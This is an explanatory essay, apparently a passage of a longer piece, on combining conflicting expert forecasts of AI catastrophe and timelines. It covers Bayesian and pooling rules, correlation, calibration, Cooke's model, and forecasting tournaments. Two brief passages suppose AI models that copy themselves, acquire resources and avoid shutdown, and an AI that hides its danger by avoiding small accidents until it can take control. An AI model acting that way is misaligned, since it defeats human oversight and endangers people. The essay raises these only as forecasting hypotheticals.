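A higher starting point lowers the answer because the experts' reports stay the same. If π goes up and B still says 50%, B must have found less evidence for a catastrophe, and A must have found more evidence against one. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and doubling the starting odds halves both factors. The listener's starting odds also double, so the answer's odds fall by half. With n experts, they fall by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹.

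The listener's prior has the opposite effect when it differs from the experts' starting point. For example, if A and B both started at 10% but the listener starts at 20%, the answer rises from 8.3% to 17%.

The answer can also fall outside the range between the two experts' estimates, which an average never can. If A and B both started at 0.1%, then even A has found evidence for a catastrophe, enough to multiply the odds by ten. Combining that evidence with B's gives a probability of 91%.

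Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and think any good rule should allow it. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug, and a colleague, working separately, is 96% sure of the same dose. Hearing this should make the first doctor more confident, even though any average of the two figures is below 97%.

Their own rule, Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies the two people's odds, which gives 99.9% in the doctors' case. It matches Bayes' rule if, for example, the probability that the other person reports q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on an earlier proof that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. The paper also argues that laypeople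 can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

If A and B used Upco on each other, both would end up at 1%. In its basic form, the rule treats 50% as the view of someone with no evidence, so B would give up their opinion completely. That would be a mistake if B had moved from 10% to 50% for good reasons. Easwaran and colleagues deal with this by letting the "break-even point", the probability that counts as no evidence either way, vary. In their example, three friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. It is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun has added nothing. If both experts have a break-even point of π, Upco becomes the shared-prior formula.

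### Evidence about causes

The formula assumes that the experts' evidence bears directly on the outcome. Easwaran and colleagues show what can go wrong when it doesn't, using the example of a coin drawn from an urn of fair coins and biased coins that land heads two times in three. Two people have separate evidence about which kind of coin it is, and both give heads a 60% chance. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, but no coin in the urn has a chance above 67%. Each person also thinks there is a 60% chance that the coin is biased. The right approach is to combine those beliefs first and then work out the chance of heads, which is 62%.

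AI experts may be in a similar position. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60% chance if advanced AI is hard to control and a 0.5% chance if it is easy, and all of the experts' evidence is about which of these is true. A's 1% then implies a 0.8% credence that control is hard, and B's 50% implies 83%. If both experts started at 10% for a catastrophe, they started at 16% for control being hard. Combining their evidence gives 18% for control being hard and 11% for a catastrophe, compared with 8.3% in the earlier calculation. Adding more experts could never move the answer above 60% or below 0.5%.

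The experts may also have the same evidence and interpret it differently, which is likely when everyone reads the same papers. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two meteorologists study the same data, which support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure of having read the data correctly. If both say 55%, their agreement is evidence about what the data support, and the combined figure is 58%. Treating them as having separate evidence about the rain itself would wrongly give 60%.

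### Bias and reliability

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) reports that most early supra-Bayesian models assumed that the experts' errors were jointly normal and that the decision maker knew their sizes and correlations. For a yes-or-no event, a similar model can use log odds.

Suppose that when a catastrophe is coming, an expert's log odds y follow a normal curve with centre c₁, and that when none is coming they follow one with centre c₀. Both curves have standard deviation s. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives

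new log odds = old log odds + k(y − m), where m = (c₁ + c₀)/2 and k = (c₁ − c₀)/s².

Here m is the break-even point in log odds, which is higher for an expert who tends to exaggerate the danger. The number k measures how closely the expert's figures follow the truth. If k is 1, the listener accepts the expert's evidence at face value. If k is ½, the expert's figures are twice as far from break-even, in log odds, as the evidence justifies. If k is 0, the listener ignores the expert.

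The table applies this to A and B, assuming their errors are independent and the listener starts at 10%. Each expert has a break-even point of 10% and k is 1, except where a row lists different values.

| Listener's view of the experts | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both at face value | 8.3% |
| B exaggerates the risk (break-even point 20%) | 3.9% |
| A understates the risk (break-even point 5%) | 16% |
| Both of these biases | 7.9% |
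| B's k is ½ | 2.9% |
| A's k is ½ | 23% |
| Both have a k of ½ | 9.1% |

Biases in opposite directions nearly cancel, but doubting only one expert changes the answer severalfold. The last row is the same as averaging the log odds.

### Correlated experts

Mulligan objects to Upco mainly because it ignores dependence between experts. In one of his examples, three gamblers win equally often. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system based on past results. All three give the same horse an 80% chance. The first gambler should hardly react to the second, whose method is almost identical, but has good reason to become more confident on hearing from the third. Upco gives 94% whichever of the two estimates is combined with the first gambler's. Since experts almost always share some training or data, Mulligan considers the rule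 useless in practice.

In the normal model, correlation reduces the number of experts that the listener effectively has. Suppose n experts are equally reliable and, once the outcome is fixed, the log odds of every pair have a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. For example, suppose ten experts all say 10%. The last two columns show what a listener should conclude if everyone started at 5% or at 20%.

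| Correlation | Independent experts they are worth | Answer if everyone started at 5% | Answer if everyone started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98.9% | 0.0075% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 43% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 5.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 12% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

With no correlation, the same ten reports imply that a catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible, depending on the probability the experts started from. Few people would accept either conclusion, because few would believe that ten AI experts each had separate evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of experts would provide only as much evidence as two independent ones.

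Correlation in the evidence also makes the answer for A and B depend less on where they started. With independent evidence, starting points of 1%, 10% and 50% led to answers of 50%, 8.3% and 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the answers are 18%, 8.9% and 4.5%. As the correlation approaches 1, all three answers approach 9.1%.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest using exponents to correct for dependence between opinions. If five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, the listener raises each person's odds to the power of 3/5 before multiplying. Mulligan objects that they use the same exponents to reflect skill, which can produce strange results. If a listener at 40% gives an exponent of 2 to an expert who says 70%, the listener ends up at 78%, more confident than the expert. But that problem comes from exponents above one, which imply that the expert has underrated their own evidence.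 Positive correlation between equally good experts calls for exponents below one.

### Allowing for an unreliable expert

So far the listener has known how reliable each expert is. More realistically, the listener might think that C and D are each probably as accurate as they say, but that either could be badly wrong. In a model of this, the listener gives each expert a 90% chance of being reliable. A reliable expert's central date differs from the true date by a normally distributed error with the spread their interval implies. An unreliable expert's central date is unrelated to the true date and equally likely to fall anywhere in the fifty years from 2027. Before hearing from either expert, the listener considers every date in those fifty years equally likely to be the true one.

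C's and D's central dates are 20 years apart. If both were reliable, that gap would be more than three standard deviations, so it is evidence that one of them is unreliable.

| Possibility | Before the reports | After the reports | Where the true date probably is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reliable | 81% | 7% | Around 2031 |
| Only C reliable | 9% | 44% | Around 2030 |
| Only D reliable | 9% | 44% | Around 2050 |
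| Neither reliable | 1% | 5% | Anywhere in the fifty years |

The listener's distribution for the date now has two peaks, a narrow one around 2030 with about half the probability and a broad one around 2050 with about 44%. If the listener had been certain that both experts were reliable, the distribution would have had a single peak close to C's date, because C claims to be much more precise.

Allowing for unreliability matters even more for C and E, whose intervals of 2028–2032 and 2040–2044 are equally narrow. A listener certain that both are reliable concludes that AI will arrive around 2036, a date that both experts considered almost impossible. But nobody is that certain about a forecaster, and if each expert has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being unreliable, the listener puts 87% on exactly one of them being wrong, and the forecast again peaks at 2030 and 2042.

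The two peaks for C and E are the same size only because the listener started with no preference between the dates. If the listener had thought dates around 2030 three times as likely as dates around 2042, the first peak would be three times as large as the second. A difference in the experts' track records would also make the peaks unequal.

The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no event, even though it has no dates to form peaks. A listener might start at 10%, as A and B did, and then become sure that exactly one of them is reliable without being able to tell which. This listener would give equal weight to 1% and 50% and arrive at the linear pool's 25.5%.

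### Hinton's two figures

Experts' estimates also become correlated because experts listen to each other. In June 2024, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures for the risk in a question-and-answer session that METR published. His independent impression, before taking account of other people's opinions, was above 50%. His all-things-considered view, which does take account of them, was 10–20%, so other people's opinions had cut his odds by at least a factor of four.

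Someone who can ask only Hinton should probably use his 10–20%, because it draws on more people's knowledge. But anyone combining his answer with other experts' should use his independent impression, because the 10–20% already includes some of those experts' views and pooling it would count them twice.

Suppose B talks to A, averages their log odds and moves from 50% to 9.1%. A listener who then averages the log odds of B's new figure and A's 1% gets 3.1%, which gives A's original estimate three-quarters of the weight. The distortion is worse with the multiplying formula. If both experts started at 10% and B adopts their combined answer of 8.3%, combining that with A's 1% gives 0.8%, which is lower than A's own estimate even though B's evidence had raised B's estimate from 10% to 50%.

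Easwaran and colleagues give an example in which three experts agree that a claim is probably true. Two give it a 60% chance, and the third gives it 80%. If their evidence is independent, the third should move to 90%. But if the first two talk before reporting, both will say 69%, and the third will wrongly move to 95%. Raising the first two experts' odds to the power ½ brings the answer back to 90%.

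Most published estimates of AI risk aren't labeled as either independent impressions or all-things-considered views, which also take other experts' opinions into account. If many are all-things-considered views, the experts' independent impressions are further apart than the published figures, and agreement between the figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Even independent impressions are not fully independent, since people form them from the same papers and arguments.

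### What 241 language models add

Language models' answers are an extreme case of dependence. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%.

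If the models' errors were independent, 241 answers with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points would be enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.6 points. If every model had also started from a prior of 5% and the answers were based on separate evidence, the shared-prior formula would put the odds of a catastrophe at more than 10⁷⁶ to 1.

Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, and doesn't regard them as independent judgments. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Newer models' answers are also closer together, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5 for older models, possibly because newer models share more training data.

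The narrow spread can't show how accurate the models are, because they could all be making similar errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 together would be only as informative as two independent experts. If the models only repeat published surveys, they add nothing for someone who has already taken those surveys into account.

One of Kauk's results is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive. Kauk warns that price is an imperfect measure of capability and suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

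### Where the likelihoods come from

The main objection to the supra-Bayesian approach is that the likelihoods are guesses. To learn how often people like A say 1% before a catastrophe, someone would need a collection of similar questions, including some where the catastrophe happened, but no question about an AI catastrophe has resolved. More generally, Dietrich and List question where anyone would get such a detailed model and whether a group's members would ever agree on one.

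Easwaran and colleagues share this doubt, even though they think Bayes' rule is the correct standard. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university can't already have assigned a probability to each opinion the professor might express. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. With two yes-or-no questions and two other people who round their answers to the nearest 10%, there are over 300,000 combinations. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a shortcut for this reason.

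Mulligan recommends a different shortcut, from Christian Genest and Mark Schervish. For each expert, the listener specifies only the average answer they expected, μ, and a coefficient λ for how much independent insight the expert adds. The listener's new probability is then

p + λ₁(q₁ − μ₁) + λ₂(q₂ − μ₂),

where p is the prior. With a prior of 10%, an expected answer of 10% from each expert and coefficients of 0.3, A's and B's reports give 19%. This needs far fewer inputs than a full joint distribution, but the coefficients are still guesses. If they are both ½, the formula gives 25.5%, the same as the linear pool.

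The usual reply to the objection, based on that match, is that pooling rules depend on the same kind of assumptions, only unstated. Averaging A's and B's probabilities gives the same result as this formula with one particular choice of coefficients. Averaging their log odds amounts to assuming that both experts exaggerate their evidence twofold, or that their errors are almost perfectly correlated. Pennock and Wellman make a similar point about building a model from a single expert's opinions. The modeller has to decide whether to correct for typical biases, and not correcting for them may itself distort what the expert believes.

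Pooling also involves guesswork, as the reply shows, but that doesn't make the supra-Bayesian's guesses any better. A listener who is free to choose the starting point can get any answer from 1% to 50% out of A's and B's reports, and could easily choose the answer they already believed. A simple average leaves less room for that. Anyone who uses the supra-Bayesian approach should therefore show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

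A and B could help narrow the choice by saying what probability they would have given before looking at the evidence, what evidence each thinks the other lacks, and how much other people's opinions have changed their estimates.

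## Taking conflict as a sign that someone is miscalibrated

A listener who doesn't want to guess likelihoods could check how A's and B's earlier forecasts turned out. People who recommend this think that averaging a good forecaster with a bad one wastes what the good one knows. Averaging A's 1% with B's 50% gives 25.5%, which is far too high if A's figure is well founded and about half what it should be if B's is. They therefore treat a conflict between ranges as a reason to find out who is reliable before combining anything. This works only if at least one expert is reliable and the listener can tell which.

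### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

In the classic experiment, described in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the true value. According to the passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside, so the ranges were right about a third of the time. Alpert and Raiffa didn't think it was enough to tell everyone to widen their ranges, because the results varied so much between people and between questions.

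People's 90% intervals usually contain the truth between 30% and 60% of the time, according to the research reviewed by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. When professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management answered questions about their own fields, their intervals contained the truth 40–60% of the time, though some were meant to be 95% intervals. Currency experts' intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead were right 40–56% of the time, no better than those of well-informed novices. Auditors' 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, but the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers. Weather forecasters, who have years of practice at giving probabilities, are quite well calibrated, according to a 1981 research review excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023).

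To find out what expertise adds, McKenzie and his coauthors gave 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, the same 40 questions. Half were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group were experts on one half and novices on the other. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed about as often as the novices' did. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. So expertise is a reason to trust C's and D's central dates, but not the widths of their intervals.

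Some people defend narrow intervals. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, many people would still prefer the first estimate, even though the price falls outside it. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* makes a similar point about everyday talk, where someone expected for dinner says "5:30ish" rather than "between 5 and 8". A reader replied that people can still widen the range when someone asks for 90%. If C and D were asked for 90% intervals but gave everyday ranges, closer to 50% intervals, their real 90% intervals would be roughly 2025–2035 and 2026–2074, which overlap.

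These hit rates also affect how strongly a conflict is evidence of miscalibration. If errors are independent and normal and the intervals are equally wide, two calibrated 90% intervals are disjoint about 2% of the time. Two nominal 90% intervals that each contain the truth only half the time are disjoint 34% of the time. A listener who thought both kinds of pair were equally common and then saw disjoint intervals would be 94% sure that the pair was overconfident.

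A conflict between two experts' ranges is evidence against both experts. In Cooke's 49 studies, only 26% of the experts passed the calibration test at the 5% level. If C and D were drawn at random from that group, there would be a 7% chance that both passed, a 38% chance that exactly one did, and a 55% chance that neither did.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's own method, which he set out in a 1991 book and called the classical model, uses test questions to decide how much weight each expert deserves. It has four steps:

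1. **Test questions.** Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% point for a set of quantities, often ten or more, from their own field. The analyst knows the true values or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
2. **Calibration score.** An expert's three points divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that the expert actually gets s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. With N questions, this is roughly the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI.
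3. **Information score.** The analyst compares each answer with a flat distribution over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. The more tightly an expert concentrates the probability, the higher the score.
4. **Cut-off and weights.** Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The others are weighted in proportion to calibration times information, and the analyst uses those weights in a linear pool. The usual cut-off is whichever one gives the pool its best score on the test questions.

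Suppose C and D each answer 20 test questions with 90% intervals. C's intervals typically cover a tenth of the range of possible answers and D's cover half, so D's are about five times as wide as C's, as in their AI forecasts.

| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | – | – | – |
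| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 0.01 |
| D | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

C's intervals contained the truth 12 times out of 20, which is good compared with the experiments above. Even so, C gets only 3% of the weight, and the pooled interval for AI is 2037–2060, compared with 2028–2058 under equal weights. With any cut-off above 0.006, C drops out and the pooled interval is just D's, 2040–2060.

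C's intervals were almost five times as informative as D's, but this hardly helped C, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The scores also depend on the number of questions. With the same proportions on only ten questions, C would score 0.10 and pass a cut-off of 0.05. Intervals that are too wide also lower the score. An expert whose intervals contained the truth all 20 times, with the true values split evenly around the medians, would score 0.24, well below D's score.

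### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights have an unfair advantage if the same questions are used to set the weights and judge the result. Robert Clemen tested them more strictly in 2008 by removing one question at a time, setting the weights on the rest and predicting the removed answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke objected that the test is biased. Removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

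In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported on 33 newer studies. They used 80% of the test questions to set the experts' weights, graded the combined forecasts on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. The grade was calibration multiplied by information, and the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had only about three-quarters of their calibration score. Someone who mainly wants the interval to contain the truth could read the same results as support for equal weights.

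All of this assumes that the test questions resemble the question of interest. An analyst who tested C and D on recent AI benchmarks might get very different weights from one who tested them on how fast companies adopt new technology. Both kinds of question seem relevant to when advanced AI will arrive.

### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the closest thing to a set of test questions for AI risk. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

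The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the groups of participants. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have.

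Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
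| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they probably provide little more evidence than one question, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the outcomes are independent evidence. Averaging the tournament's figures for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 12% from the experts and 2.1% from the superforecasters, gives 9.5% with the experts weighted 3 to 1 and 7% with equal weights.

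On climate technology, the experts' optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual total was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which happened to help them on AI.

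The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate people gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. So this record gives no reason to move towards either A or B.

### People who could predict the other forecasters

The tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who did this well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The organisers call this skill intersubjective accuracy. The measure is attractive because researchers can compute it without waiting until 2100. Someone who can predict what others will say has probably understood their arguments, and may be good at forecasting in general.

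Some participants may predict the group's answers well only because they assume that others think as they do and their own view happens to be close to the group's. If most participants say about 2%, A will then look more perceptive than B without knowing anything more about AI. The group can also be wrong, as the superforecasters were on the AI benchmarks. A participant who predicted their answers perfectly would have known only what a mistaken group believed. The organisers introduced the measure as a possible early sign of reliability and were still testing it. The 2025 results are a reason to give it little weight, because participants who were more accurate about the world did not tend to give lower estimates.

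### AI progress since the tournament

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

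In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. As late as that summer, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%. Most forecasters had also expected AI to need until the end of 2026 to reach 80% reliability on software tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April.

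Todd is not a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and he chose what to score. But he includes his own misses. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

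Some people who are very worried about AI have done well at predicting it. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. These are only the staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts, so colleagues with worse results may be missing. Some of the three overestimated progress on two coding and research benchmarks.

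This record favours C over D on dates, but it provides much less evidence about A and B. If A had assumed slow progress and now accepts that progress is rapid, applying the roughly fivefold difference in odds between LEAP's two scenarios would raise A's 1% to about 5%. The rest of the gap between A and B depends on what capable systems will do and how people will respond to them.

### Does skill on short questions carry over?

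The argument for trusting forecasters with good records is that they have shown sound habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and not being swayed by a good story. Those habits should help on any subject, including AI risk. The tournament's participants did beat the public by a wide margin on questions in several fields.

But on most ordinary questions, forecasters do well by assuming that things will go on as before. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the two formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. An unprecedented catastrophe would break the trend, and a forecaster can build an excellent record without ever having to predict such a break.

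A track record is also weak evidence of calibration on very small probabilities. Suppose A has given 1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance was 3%. There is about a one in five chance that at most one of them will happen, and A will then look well calibrated even though the estimates were three times too low. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a survey of the public for the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested how much less.

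A good record of forecasting AI itself may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe either, because whether a catastrophe happens depends on political and social questions as well as technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, tried to describe the next five years. The essay's technical predictions mostly came true, but those about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that the methods behind the successful forecasts, such as extending straight lines on a logarithmic graph, don't work in those areas.

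Choosing forecasters by their track records doesn't produce a single answer. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, according to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The XPT superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by then. These are different outcomes, but the gap is wide enough that someone who wants to rely on good forecasters still has to choose between the two groups.

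### Looking for better test questions

If the usual questions provide little information about catastrophe, researchers can write more informative ones. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed new tournaments that would score forecasters on short-term questions chosen for their relevance to long-term debates. A suitable question can be answered within a few years, and its answer would change people's minds about the long-term risk.

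Suppose A thinks an early warning event is 10% likely and B thinks it is 60% likely. If it happens, A's probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to 5% and B's from 50% to 60%. To be consistent, A's probability must fall to 0.56% and B's to 35% if it doesn't happen. The outcome also tests the experts, because B gave the event six times the probability that A did. If the experts start with equal weights, which are then adjusted for how well each predicted the outcome, the linear pool moves from 25.5% to 52% if the event happens and to 11% if it doesn't.

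McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched for such events systematically. They interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters, asking which plausible events would greatly change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. An event that makes another more or less likely can lead to a further question, so the questions form a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their extinction forecast. A question's value of information combines these two estimates, so an alarming event that nobody expects scores low.

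On average, the questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keep 5% of voters from taking part in a national election. But even the most informative question, about AI causing many deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, had only 6.3% of the value of a perfectly informative question. These figures are rough because they come from eight people's quick judgments about remote events.

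The two sides also want different evidence. McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts also wanted to know how capable AI becomes and whether developers have made it safe. An event could therefore settle the question for one side without changing the other side's view.

An earlier project suggests that some disagreements depend little on what happens in the near future. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

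Percentage points slightly understate how much new evidence could narrow the disagreement. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That is less than one point, but it would shrink the gap in odds from about 330-fold to 33-fold if the concerned group stayed at 25%. The larger obstacle was that the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

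### Forecasting smaller harms

Small disasters happen more often than large ones, so they provide more chances to check a forecaster's accuracy. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast harms of many sizes. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) says these harms range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity, and thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses.

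The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which does its own research, and the institute updates it weekly. At launch, it gave an AI-caused catastrophe a probability of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites LEAP experts' forecasts of 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same years, which don't assume slow or rapid progress.

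On ordinary questions, AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935; Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as Alexander points out, and about a year before that contest they did significantly worse on conditional questions. AIRO includes some conditional questions, such as how the risk changes if AI improves faster than expected.

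Within a few years, AIRO should have a record on smaller harms. Using it to judge forecasts of a catastrophe requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as large as a disaster that kills a thousand people. It is about 60 times less likely than the smaller disaster if every tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, but 800,000 times less likely if every tenfold increase cuts the probability to a tenth. And if the danger is an AI system that deliberately avoids causing small accidents until it can take control, we may learn nothing about it from the number of small accidents.

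### Who takes part, and what they gain

People who think AI might kill everyone have an obvious reason to specialize in AI risk, so a panel of specialists will include many who were worried before they studied the subject. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined such an unusual project were especially open to unusual ideas.

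Selection affects low estimates too. Researchers who think the subject is silly rarely study it or answer surveys about it, so those who do give low estimates may never have looked closely at the arguments. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on questions that mostly resolved within two years, where predicting no dramatic change is usually right. That experience could make them good judges of exaggerated claims, or slow to recognise a real exception.

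Both sides can also gain from what they say. Harford lists attention and reputation among the reasons for making forecasts. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose method worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes. A frightening estimate can attract donations to a safety organisation or make a company's product sound powerful. A reassuring one can help a company avoid regulation, or protect the reputation of a scientist who has spent years calling the danger imaginary. Neither kind of forecaster is likely to face consequences for being wrong about a catastrophe several decades away.

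These motives could bias A as easily as B, so they are no reason to discount only the expert one already disagrees with. Better recruitment could show how much selection matters. The same reader proposed adding university staff and doctoral students from unrelated fields, who would commit about as much time as the other participants. If they studied the arguments and ended up near the superforecasters, the experts' higher estimates would look more like a result of who chooses to study AI risk.

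## Widening the uncertainty, or declining to give a number

If nobody can tell which expert is more reliable, a listener can conclude that both ranges are too narrow. When two people's ranges for the same quantity lie far apart, at least one of them has probably left out a source of error. For example, C may have ignored how long it takes to build power stations, or D may have ignored how much AI speeds up AI research. The listener doesn't need to know which mistake it was, because the gap gives a rough idea of how large such mistakes are, and the listener can widen everyone's range by that much.

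Some people keep the whole range from 1% to 50% without picking a point in it, and others refuse to use the experts' numbers at all.

### Hidden errors in physical measurements

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, with newer and more precise ones. They counted how often the two differed by more than 2.3 of the old measurement's stated standard deviations. If the stated errors were right and followed a normal curve, this would happen 2% of the time. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that it happened about 10–40% of the time. Physicists can repeat their measurements and check their instruments, and they still understated their uncertainty. AI forecasters can do neither, so it would be surprising if their ranges were more complete.

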